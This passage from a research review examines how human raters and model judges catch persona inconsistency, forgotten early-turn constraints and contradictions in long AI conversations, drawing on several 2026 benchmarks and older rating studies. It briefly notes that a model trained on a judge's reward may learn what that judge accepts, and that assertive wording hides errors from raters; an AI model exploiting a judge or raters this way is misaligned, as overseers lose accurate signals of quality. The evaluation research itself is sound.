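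Elangovan and colleagues add that people tend to make random errors while models tend to make systematic ones, and agreement statistics can't reveal an error that a judge makes consistently. Raters and the model could also both accept Ethan's line about joining the rescue organisation, the raters because they skimmed his description and the model because it never saw the earlier lines.

How much raters agree depends on what they judge. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, annotators were unanimous on 90 of 100 judgments about what characters knew. When labeling characters' actions, the annotators matched one another less well than the automatic judge matched their majority, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' study. Averages also hide disagreement. In *DynSess* (2026), three annotators scored conversations with ten role-playing models. Their average scores for the models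 correlated above 0.8, but their scores for individual conversations correlated less strongly.

### Training on the measure

Abdulhai and colleagues then used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play the simulated users, not the assistant. They first trained the model to imitate the collected dialogues (supervised fine-tuning), then applied reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward came entirely from the judge, with no human labels. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022) describes a precedent by Song and colleagues, whose reward came from natural language inference.

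| Prompt-to-line consistency | Before training | After imitation only | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Lessons (simulated student) | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Therapy (simulated patient) | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Imitation was enough for casual conversation, but the students and patients became more consistent only with PPO. The trained patients' consistency still fell slightly, from 0.953 in 10-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones. Before training, it fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

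The judge that supplied the reward also graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of the trained models' dialogue confirm the improvement, but they don't publish separate figures for those ratings. General ability to follow instructions hardly changed. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test, was 22.92% before training and 22.49% after.

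A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the trained patients at 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Without ratings of the untrained patients, we can't tell from these scores whether training made them rigid. But the reward does favour rigidity, since a Henry who never opens up gets a higher reward than one who does, going by the verdict Henry received. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes.

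Some newer methods try to separate drift from development. The scoring guide in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) has separate scales for stable identity and values and for emotional development. Feelings that reverse abruptly without events to justify the change get the lowest score on the second scale. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) describes a system that updates a character's description only when enough episodes have passed since the last update and the evidence spans several episodes, including some significant events. Its example is Chandler Bing, from the sitcom *Friends*, who avoids commitment at first and marries several seasons later. Under these rules, one therapy session would not be enough to rewrite Henry's description. But his confession may reveal something he had been hiding rather than a change, and raters could still disagree about that.

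### Real people are inconsistent too

A rater who judges whether a persona is believable also needs to know how consistent real people are. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* introduces CoCoEval, a scheme for comparing human and simulated conversations on ten kinds of behaviour. Its logical contradiction category covers conflicts with the speaker's earlier statements or profile, so it includes persona inconsistencies.

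Five PhD students read 36 passages of 30 turns each and marked every turn that showed one of the ten behaviours. Some passages came from real meetings and debates and GPT-4.1 wrote the others, but the students didn't know which were which. The researchers measured agreement by correlating the number of turns each student marked per passage with the average of the other four. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings of the passages were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

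| Behaviour | Agreement between students | Turns marked, average per student |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 0.728 | 33.4 |
| Off topic | 0.423 | 11.6 |
| Repetition | 0.370 | 18.4 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.358 | 4.4 |
| Evasive answer | 0.356 | 16.8 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 0.256 | 2.4 |
| Unclear intent | 0.212 | 9.8 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.211 | 6.0 |
| Redundant information | 0.200 | 10.4 |
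| Misunderstanding | 0.001 | 4.6 |

Students agreed most on interruptions, which are often visible in the turn itself. Their agreement on contradictions and misunderstandings was too low to distinguish from chance. Both were rare, so one or two extra marks could change the result. But the method is lenient, because it counts two students as agreeing even if they marked different turns in the same passage.

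Ambiguity probably contributed as well. In one real meeting about designing a remote control, a designer agrees that carpeted walls absorb infrared light and, two turns later, says that walls reflect it. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the researchers used for larger counts, labeled the later remark a contradiction, but the designer may have been talking about bare walls.

Across 300 passages from real conversations, o4-mini found an average of 0.17 contradictions per 30 turns, and none in GPT-4.1's versions of the same passages. For consistency, o4-mini gave the human conversations 5.2 out of 10 and GPT-4.1's between 8.2 and 9.6, depending on how many turns GPT-4.1 wrote at a time. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to include inconsistent behaviour about as often as people do, it included too much and scored as low as 1.3.

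People talking to chatbots were inconsistent too. In 25 conversations from a public collection, o4-mini found 13 contradictions by the user, or 0.52 per 30-turn passage. It found none when GPT-4.1 played the user. These counts are rough, since o4-mini's counts hardly correlated with the students' (0.044). If they are even approximately right, a rater who expects perfect consistency would mark down a faithful transcript of a real person.

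How many contradictions are acceptable depends on what the persona is for. A simulated patient should contradict himself about as often as real patients do, so one contradiction in a long session is not a failure. Rosa's operator probably wants none at all. Raters who don't know which standard applies will choose their own, and their labels will differ even when they have noticed the same things.

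## Constraints set in early turns and later forgotten

A user's instruction is usually a clearer standard for raters than a persona. Raters may disagree about whether Henry has stepped out of character, but a 220-word reply clearly breaks a 150-word limit. It is harder to know which instructions still apply, because users add, change and drop rules as a conversation goes on.

### Keeping track of the rules

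For each reply, a rater has to collect the instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and in the user's messages so far, strike out any that the user has cancelled or replaced, and check the reply against the rest. The user's next message may change the list, so the rater has to update it at every turn.

Suppose Priya is using an AI system to plan a family reunion. A turn here means a user's message and the reply to it, as in most of the benchmarks below. In turn 1 Priya asks for replies under 150 words and no exclamation marks. In turn 3 she asks for a warm tone without jokes, and in turn 5 she sets a limit of £20 a head. In turn 6 she mentions that her father uses a wheelchair. In turn 8 she says the replies are too short and can run to 300 words.

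| Rule | Stated in turn | Replies to check by turn 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 1 (replaced in turn 8) | 7 |
| Under 300 words | 8 | 8 |
| No exclamation marks | 1 | 15 |
| Warm tone, no jokes | 3 | 13 |
| No more than £20 a head | 5 | 11 |
| Places her father can enter | 6 (implied) | 10 |
| Total | | 64 |

A rater who marks every reply makes 64 checks by turn 15. Marking only the last reply takes five checks, but the rater still has to read all of Priya's messages to know what to check. Some checks are quick because the constraint doesn't apply, as when the reply words an invitation and the constraint is a price limit, but the rater has to decide that it doesn't apply.

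Because the word limit changes after turn 7, a 200-word reply is a violation in turn 7 but acceptable in turn 8. A rater who overlooks the change may wrongly flag as many as eight replies, and one who remembers only the new limit will miss any violation in the first seven. The wheelchair is even harder to account for, because Priya never states a rule about it. If the system suggests a restaurant up a flight of stairs, the rater must remember her father's wheelchair and know about the stairs.

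Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, define a simpler version of this task formally. A conversation is x = (s, u_1, a_1, …, u_{n−1}, a_{n−1}, u_n), where s is an optional system prompt, each u is a message from the user and each a is an earlier reply. The model being tested writes the final response, r. Each of the k constraints is stated at some turn and has a verifier, v_j(x, r), which equals 1 if the response satisfies constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. The response passes only if it satisfies them all:

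pass(x, r) = v_1(x, r) × v_2(x, r) × … × v_k(x, r)

The verifiers are multiplied together, so one broken rule fails the whole response. If a system obeyed each of Priya's five rules 95% of the time, independently, it would obey all five in about 77% of replies. This definition keeps every constraint in force until the end, so Priya's word limit would need an end turn as well as a starting turn. Each verifier has its constraint built in, but a rater starts with only x and r.

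### How often models break earlier rules

The more often models break constraints, the more violations raters have to catch. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. Its 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", came from real chats and were introduced in several ways. A language model judged every reply against each constraint in force. The table shows how many percentage points the share of fully compliant replies fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

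| How the user set the constraints | Average fall, all models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One in turn 1 | 26 | 11 |
| Three in turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | 23 | 12 |
| One, then another every ten turns, up to three | 65 | 40 |
| A random mixture of these | 27 | 9 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of more than 11% for a single constraint and more than 40% for several, which are close to the results for Gemini, the best model tested. The average model did much worse. The fall of 65 points overstates forgetting, because the first reply had to satisfy one constraint and the last had to satisfy three. The group given three constraints from the start is a fairer test, and its average fall was 38 points. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its turn 1 level, then often declined faster than before.

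In the random mixture, most models complied fully in fewer than 60% of replies by turn 50, so a rater would encounter a broken rule in more than 40% of them. By comparison, ABC-Eval's raters reported contradictions and needless repetitions in about 5% of chatbot responses. Ordinary chats probably contain fewer violations than the random mixture, because Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints that models tend to satisfy without being asked.

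Some of the failures are the judge's mistakes. In a separate test, the judge failed 11.5% of model answers written to satisfy a constraint and passed 0.7% of those written to violate it. Some of the answers it failed may really have broken the constraint, since the researchers inspected only a subset. A constant error rate would make models look worse at every turn but could not produce a decline over the conversation.

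Xu and colleagues found no such decline in conversations of four to ten turns. They tested 14 models on 1,245 tasks with formatting constraints and used a program to check the final responses. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. It rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the number of turns made no detectable difference. Models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the final response.

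The two results may differ because 50 turns are many more than ten. They may also differ because the models in SEQUOR continued from their own earlier replies, so a model that broke a rule once had a bad example in its context from then on. In COMPLEXIF, a stronger model had written the earlier replies.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 209 Chinese tasks lasting 12 to 76 turns, provides some evidence that earlier replies affect how well models do later in a dialogue. In one group of tasks, the user mentions an important fact in passing and never repeats it. Seventeen models averaged 44.3% on these tasks when they continued from their own replies, 53.4% when they continued from GPT-5.5's replies, and 41.2% when they were given only the user's messages. Ye and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's replies helped by turning the user's aside into an explicit condition. A restated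 condition might help a rater in the same way.

In one of these tasks, the user complains in turn 2 about cat hair on the couch. After more than forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks in turn 45 for ten flowers for the home, "e.g. lilies, roses". Lilies can kill cats, and so can some of the other flowers a model might suggest. Grok 4.5 accounted for the cat by leaving out lilies, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. A rater who remembers the cat could make the same mistake if they don't know which flowers are dangerous.

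Another task involves the prices of a software subscription. Over 38 turns, the basic monthly fee goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, while the user also changes the annual discount several times and rejects two other proposals. To check the final price list, a rater has to find the latest value of every item and recalculate the annual price, because a list with an outdated price would look just as professional.

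GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 22 model configurations tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Some tasks have more than a hundred requirements, and Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also audited 1,875 real conversations with a Chinese chatbot, using a language model to label the main fault in each. About a third (643) had one of the six kinds of multi-turn failure that the benchmark tests, most often a failure to carry out accumulated requirements exactly. But these conversations came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, so the rate among all conversations is probably lower.

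### What a rubric question does for the judge

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to grade responses in MultiChallenge. Experienced human raters first judged six models' responses to its 273 conversations, and two more layers of reviewers checked their work. Model judges then graded the same responses, either by applying general criteria for the kind of failure being tested to the whole conversation, or by answering a rubric question that a person had written for that conversation.

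| What the conversation tests | Match with human raters, whole conversation | Match with human raters, rubric question |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction from turn 1 | 44% | 92% |
| Using a fact the user mentioned earlier | 38% | 95% |
| Editing the right version of a text | 32% | 95% |
| Staying consistent with earlier replies | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

The paper's text gives the overall figures as 36% and 93%. Even the higher of the two figures for the whole conversation is worse than it sounds, because the human raters passed only about 23% of the responses. A judge that failed everything would have matched them about 77% of the time. If a match means the same pass or fail verdict, the model judges must have approved at least half of the responses that people rejected, and possibly more than 80%. Judges would be this lenient if they looked for a good answer to the last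 message and overlooked the earlier rule. These judges date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

A rubric question, such as the one about nuts in the desserts, lets the judge check a response without remembering the earlier constraint, but only because the question's writer has already remembered it. That work takes time. Trained people needed an average of 73.6 minutes to finish each test conversation when they started from a draft by language models, and 154.4 minutes when they started from nothing. These times include editing the whole conversation, so writing the question alone would take less, but a company that collects thousands of ratings a week could hardly spend even ten minutes on each.

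The 93% also comes from questions that were easier than a random selection, because the researchers left out conversations whose rubric question was too hard for the model judges. Each question covers only one requirement, so a dessert without nuts would pass even if it broke another of the user's rules. A rubric also can't catch a violation that its writer overlooked.

Some requirements can't be checked from the final response alone. Xu and colleagues deleted 462 rubric items from their benchmark because those items concerned a particular earlier reply or the whole conversation. To know whether the system obeyed Priya's word limit throughout, a rater has to look at all 15 replies.

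### Rules that code can check

A program can check some constraints exactly, such as word counts, banned words and required phrases, but people are poor at this. One Hy-MultiTurn task asks for a government notice in which a common Chinese character appears no more than seven times, the word for "responsibility" appears exactly three times in three different paragraphs, and one paragraph has exactly two more commas than another. The user sets these rules in turns 2 and 8 and asks for the final version in turn 21. Even a rater who remembered every rule would have to count characters and commas to check them. Ye and colleagues use a program to score these tasks and three language models to score the rest.

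Programs can also be stricter than a person. In one COMPLEXIF task, the user asks in turn 3 for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. In turn 4 he asks for a final revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program marked the response as a failure. A rater who had forgotten the rule would see nothing wrong, and one who remembered it might accept "Sea-light" as close enough.

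People choose the threshold at which a checking program passes a response. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) describes programs that score compliance with formatting and vocabulary rules from 0 to 1 and count 0.5 or higher as a pass. A response that half follows a rule therefore passes, whereas in COMPLEXIF a single near miss fails the whole response. Checking programs can also contain mistakes. After Xu and colleagues updated their programs, the model answers that had shown three of the tasks to be solvable no longer passed.

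Checking constraints on tone, character and implied preferences requires judgement. In another COMPLEXIF task, the system prompt creates a social media expert called Pixel whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when asked about later trends. In turn 5 the user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in Pixel's playful style, offering the "absolute latest playbook". A word search can't establish whether Pixel has admitted the limits of its knowledge, and a rater who sees the conversation without the system prompt, as in Rosa's case, would have no reason to object.

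Some early instructions tell the system not to act. In a Hy-MultiTurn task about medicines, the user says in turn 1 that staff may quarantine a batch only after a formal trigger, such as an order signed by the head of quality assurance. Later the user describes screenshots, unsigned drafts and verbal concerns, then asks for a table of quarantine actions to forward to the supply team. No trigger has occurred, so the right reply records the facts and leaves the actions out. A rater who has forgotten turn 1 would probably prefer a reply with the full table because it looks more helpful.

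Model judges don't agree perfectly on such questions either. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same responses against rubric items about tone, audience and similar matters. Any two judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the items, but the kappas were only 0.53 to 0.64, because each judge passed about 90% of the items. The choice of judge changed a model's score by about seven points on average, though the ranking of the models being judged stayed almost the same.

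### What is known about people

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often raters overlook a broken early instruction. The four benchmarks use people for other purposes. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues treat their human verdicts as correct and don't report how often two people agreed. Canaverde and colleagues inspected some of the answers used to test their judge. Xu and colleagues report no human validation. In Hy-MultiTurn, people reviewed candidate failures to confirm that the model, not the scoring, was at fault.

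*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports 153,578 labels from people who compared a model's next message with one by a professional writer. Five people judged each message for content, style and whether it was a reasonable continuation. These ratings don't show whether people catch forgotten constraints, because the preceding conversation averaged only 560 characters, roughly 100 words, and the raters had no list of earlier instructions to enforce.

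Human raters do best in studies that show them the constraint. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, two experts judged whether each of 250 responses obeyed one named constraint, and their agreement was 0.94. In *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark about video, three undergraduates made 630 such checks and all three agreed on 96% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. These figures show that people apply a stated rule consistently when someone points to it, but not whether they would have remembered the rule themselves. High agreement also doesn't rule out shared mistakes, as with Ana and Ben.

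Raters can agree less when a response nearly complies. The annotators for *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of instructions and responses, disagreed about rules such as writing only in lowercase, with some accepting small lapses and others not. If raters can only pass or fail a response, two who notice the same stray capital letter may still give opposite verdicts. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) gives annotators a third label, "partial", for such cases.

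The study closest to a rater's task is *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), in which language models revised research proposals over several turns. Raters saw the original research question, its hard constraints (such as a budget or sample size), and a proposal, without knowing which model or condition it came from. There were two sets of 55 proposals, and the number of violations a single rater reported in a set ranged from 15 to 86.

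That is almost a sixfold difference between people who had the constraints in front of them. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, and some raters may have counted small departures that others excused. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether the rater who counted 15 was missing violations or the rater who counted 86 was raising false alarms. But if raters differ this much with the rules on the screen, differences in memory can't be the only reason that labels vary.

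Keeping the list of rules up to date may also cause errors. *CompliBench* (2026) analyses mistakes by model judges checking customer-service dialogues against company guidelines. When a reply broke no rule, the judges' most common mistake was applying the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the procedure (119 cases). They overlooked important evidence in only 19 cases. People may err differently, but a rater who applies Priya's old word limit after turn 8 makes the same kind of mistake.

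ContraDoc's readers found only about a quarter of the contradictions in its documents when nobody pointed them out, which suggests that people would do much worse without the rules in view. The comparison is loose, because a rater who knows that users give instructions can look for them in the user's messages and ignore most of the rest.

COMPLEXIF's formatting tasks would allow a direct test because a program can determine whether a response is correct without relying on human judgment. Researchers could show one group of raters only the conversation and a second group the same conversation with a list of the rules in force. The difference between the groups' detection rates would measure how much having to track the rules reduces detection. The second group's errors would show how well people check a rule they can see, and including compliant responses would show how often each group reports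 violations that aren't there. The conversations are only four to ten turns long, so measuring the effect of distance would also require longer ones, with unrelated exchanges between the rule and the final response.

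## From noticing an error to marking the response down

A rater who notices the contradiction about Rosa's roast chicken may still give the conversation the top score, because the recipes were good and the contradiction did no harm. Another rater may find the conversation slightly off and take away a point without reporting a contradiction. Noticing an error and lowering a score are separate steps, so they have to be measured separately.

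A preference label mixes the two. Suppose raters compare two conversations that are equally good except that one contains a contradiction. Let d be the share of raters who notice it, and w the share of those raters who then prefer the clean conversation. If everyone else chooses at random,

P(clean conversation preferred) = d × w + (1 − d) × ½.

If 60% of raters prefer the clean conversation, it may be that only 20% noticed the contradiction and all of them acted on it, while the rest split evenly. Or everyone may have noticed it, but it hardly mattered to them. Raters need help finding contradictions in the first case, and clearer instructions about how much consistency matters in the second.

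### Marking turns and rating whole dialogues

Finch and colleagues collected both error labels and quality scores when they built ABC-Eval. They had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations, averaging 30.3 turns, with four chatbots. The students scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including consistency and overall quality. After every second conversation, they also chose the better of the two on the same scales. Trained raters from a data-labelling company, who had not taken part in the chats, then judged the same conversations by several methods. A second rater repeated the work for 100 of the conversations.

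Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots and counted how many of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference under each method. They used 32 conversations per bot, or 32 comparisons per pair.

| Method | Pairs of bots separated (0.05 level) | Pairs separated (0.01 level) | Median time per dialogue, whole method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label for self-contradiction on each turn | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 15.2 minutes |
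| Yes/no label for partner contradiction on each turn | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | (included above) |
| Consistency of each turn, 1 to 5 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 19.9 minutes |
| Consistency of the whole dialogue, 1 to 5 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2.8 minutes |
| Choice of the more consistent of two dialogues | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4.4 minutes |

Some of the self-contradiction label's advantage comes from having more data. Thirty-two conversations yield about 480 labeled chatbot messages but only 32 ratings of whole dialogues. In 32 side-by-side choices without ties, one bot has to win at least 23 for the difference to be significant. The test for these labels also treats each message as independent, which exaggerates certainty if a bot tends to contradict itself several times in the same conversation.

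The bots may also have differed more in self-contradiction than in other respects. One bot, Blender-Decode, uses the DECODE detector to choose the least contradictory of its candidate replies. The four bots had similar rates of partner contradiction, possibly by coincidence, so even perfect labels might have separated few pairs. The number of pairs separated is therefore not a measure of how well raters find errors.

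The 15.2 minutes cover the final set of ABC-Eval labels, most of which don't concern contradictions. Raters marked self-contradiction, partner contradiction and needless repetition in a single task, for $0.87 per dialogue. Finch and colleagues based the pay on a pilot run and aimed for $20 an hour, which implies about 2.6 minutes per dialogue. At that speed, a rater has about ten seconds for each of the chatbot's 15 or so messages, including the time to read the user's side. In that time, the rater has to check the message against everything earlier for all three faults.

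In their first pilot, Finch and colleagues had raters track four to nine labels at once. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18, and the raters complained that there was too much to remember. The researchers then divided the labels into smaller tasks, and alpha among raters with a graduate-level education rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the second pilot used different conversations. A developer who asks for one overall preference puts even more into a single task than the first pilot did.

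### How often two raters mark the same contradiction

Finch and colleagues chart the agreement for each label without giving exact values, but their follow-up, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, gives enough figures to reconstruct it for self-contradiction. Two raters labelled each of 1,634 chatbot responses. They agreed on 93.1% of them, and each marked about 101 as self-contradictions. These figures imply that both raters marked about 45 responses, only one marked another 113, and neither marked the remaining 1,476.

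The resulting kappa is only about 0.41, because a rater who never marked anything would have agreed with the other rater on about 94% of the responses. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.44 for partner contradictions and 0.55 for needless repetition.

Each rater marked about 44% of the self-contradictions that the other marked. If the raters raised no false alarms and missed errors independently, 44% would be their detection rate. The conversations would then contain about 230 self-contradictions, and both raters would have missed about 70 of them. False alarms would make 44% too low an estimate of the detection rate, and shared oversights like Ana and Ben's would make it too high. The ContraDoc and DECODE results suggested a low guess of 27% and a high guess of 81% for such raters, and 44% falls between them.

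### Students, crowdworkers, developers and models

The students who chatted with the bots and the raters who read the transcripts often disagreed about consistency. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had two more groups judge the ABC-Eval conversations: eight students who had only read them and three chatbot developers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for consistency, which the instructions defined as not contradicting other information in the dialogue.

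| Who is compared | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choice between two dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Two students who only read | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Two developers | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Chatting students and crowdworkers | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Chatting students and reading students | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Chatting students and developers | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Students who had held two conversations and crowdworkers who had read them agreed on which was more consistent no more often than expected by chance. The developers' agreement score of 0.82 is much higher, but it comes from only 11 pairs of conversations.

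Finch and colleagues also compared how large a difference each group saw between the bots. For consistency, the students who read transcripts and the crowdworkers gave the most similar results. The researchers suggest that people who are not part of a conversation judge its more factual qualities with greater detachment. Writing messages may also have distracted the students who chatted, as in Galantucci and Roberts's crossed chats. Labels from people who rate their own conversations and labels from people who read transcripts aren't interchangeable.

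Who qualifies also depends on the workforce. In a trial with five conversations, Finch and colleagues offered the ABC-Eval tasks to students, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and the labelling company's staff. Only the company's staff finished within two weeks. Few students took part, and few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training.

Model raters were worse than people at finding self-contradictions in 2023. Two human raters agreed with each other at an F1 of 44.3, while the DECODE detector scored 31.1 against the human labels and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 20.7. In one conversation, a chatbot says it has never heard of the singer Doja Cat, then calls her latest album amazing as soon as the user names it. ChatGPT-3.5 classified this as only a positive opinion, not a contradiction. Newer models are much better at finding contradictions in documents, so these scores are a poor guide to current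 ones.

Newer models can still judge inconsistently when the fault is a matter of degree. In *MEDAL* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged the same dialogues five times, and its verdicts varied most for the "incoherent" label, with a standard deviation of 0.105, compared with 0.018 for unsafe content.

Raters also struggle when a conversation contains more than one error. *Soda-Eval* (2024) had raters check whether GPT-4 had correctly identified problems in chatbot responses. Raters had trouble judging a response when earlier responses were already faulty, so the study used only the first flagged response in each dialogue. Even then, the average kappa between raters was 0.359. Contradictions make this problem worse. If Rosa praises a ham in turn 14, her remark contradicts turn 2 but fits turn 8, and a rater has to decide whether it is a second error or a consequence of the first.

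### Whether contradictions lower users' scores

Finch and colleagues tested whether their error labels could predict the overall quality scores. They took the scores from the students who had chatted and the labels from outside raters, so one person's general impression of a conversation could not influence both.

Consistency, emotional understanding and relevance were the three groups of measures substantially related to the students' scores. Within these groups, the yes/no turn labels generally predicted quality better than 1-to-5 ratings, and side-by-side judgements predicted it worst. The self-contradiction label also provided information that the other labels did not. Finch and colleagues found that contradictions of common sense were among the strongest predictors, while a bot's ability to express knowledge was a poor one. They show the strength of these relationships in charts, without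 exact values.

Finch and colleagues also found this relationship in 184 choices that the students made between two conversations, leaving out pairs the students could not tell apart. This is the most direct evidence that people's preferences between long conversations reflect contradictions, but it is only a correlation. A bot that contradicts itself may also be tiresome in ways the labels don't capture, and a student could have preferred the other conversation for those reasons without noticing any contradiction.

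The bots also date from 2021 or earlier and contradicted themselves about once per conversation, according to the raters' marks. Users may be less forgiving of a bot that keeps contradicting itself than of a recent model that makes one error in fifty turns.

### Confident wording and overall scores

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured more precisely how much different errors lower a response's rating. Their prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description based on a specification, or instructions for a task. They studied only single responses to single prompts, so their results can't show how raters treat an error that depends on an earlier turn.

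One group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and a different group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Misrepresenting the request is the closest match to a partner contradiction, since it includes changing a fact from an article when summarizing it. Only about 14 of the 900 responses contradicted themselves, too few to estimate reliably how much self-contradiction lowers the score.

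In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the responses, and the researchers checked about 300 to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Contradicts itself: crowdworkers | Contradicts itself: researchers |
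|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

With no instruction, crowdworkers reported misrepresentations about a third as often as the researchers did, and about a seventh as often when the text was assertive. The researchers had designed the study to look for this effect, so they were not neutral judges, but the gap is large.

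Hosking and colleagues found no significant effect of assertiveness on reports of self-contradiction, but their data could hardly have shown one. Their percentages correspond to one reported self-contradiction in each row of their table, among 59, 48 and 57 responses. Assertive wording may therefore still hide contradictions in longer conversations, where there are more to find.

Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may simply sound more assertive. Raters are less likely to report a contradiction when the chatbot sounds confident, and if confidence does raise scores, they are also more inclined to like the response.

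Raters' overall opinion of a response can also affect which errors they report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more self-contradictions in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't change whether a response contradicts itself. The researchers suspect that raters form a low opinion of a response first and then find faults to match. If so, some reported contradictions in chats may be complaints about something else.

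Asking about errors first seems to change the scores. Crowdworkers who checked a response for errors before scoring its overall quality gave scores that followed the error reports more closely, for almost every kind of error, than the scores of people who only rated quality. The checklist may have made errors count for more, but a single impression of the response can also shape both a person's error reports and their score. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from greater attention to errors.

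### Users who don't complain

Outside experiments, a user who notices a contradiction doesn't have to report it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 tagged 63% of them as failures of some kind. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, reacted openly in 12%, and reacted to some problems but not others in 9%.

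The 79% overstates how much users overlook, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so could not complain in a later one. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of noticing 50% of the failures. That figure is more relevant here, since a contradiction between turns needs at least two turns.

One tagged pattern covers conversations in which the system reverses an earlier statement without admitting the change. These reversals occurred together with confident wrong answers that users had accepted more often than the frequency of each would predict. This fits the finding that people report fewer errors in assertive text. However, the contradictions were rare, and Potts and Sudhof warn that their measure of association can exaggerate patterns among rare events.

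The tags are uncertain. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tag the same sample of conversations to measure their agreement. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.62 when the models read the transcripts and 0.84 when they read only a short report listing signals that models had picked out, such as a contradiction or a complaint. Potts and Sudhof chose the second method, but two models that read the same report will share its mistakes. For unacknowledged contradictions, kappa was only 0.54.

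A user's silence also doesn't show whether they noticed an error. Someone who sees that a recipe contradicts an earlier one may cook it anyway, open a new chat or give up. Potts and Sudhof's definition of an invisible failure includes both users who did not notice the problem and those who noticed but did not react, so it can't separate detection from tolerance either.

Potts and Sudhof also replayed 2,000 of the one-message prompts with four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original responses to under 10%. This is clear progress on single answers, but a one-message test can't show whether a model contradicts an earlier turn.

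### Preference labels for long conversations

No one appears to have directly tested whether people comparing long conversations with current models are less likely to prefer one that contains contradictions. Recent studies cover parts of the question.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one response using remembered facts about the person and the other without them. When the model was told to use the facts where relevant, people preferred the response that used them in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the other in 41.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. When it was told to use the facts wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

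The experiment suggests that raters give no credit for remembering alone. It doesn't show that people forgive contradictions, because leaving out a remembered hobby is not an error. A response that breaks an earlier instruction will probably lose only if the rater can see how that makes the answer worse, as with almonds in a tart for a child with an allergy.

In the same study, such preferences were unstable. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, but only 59% where they had called it slightly better. If a contradiction moves a rater only from "about the same" to "slightly better", the resulting label is not much more repeatable than chance.

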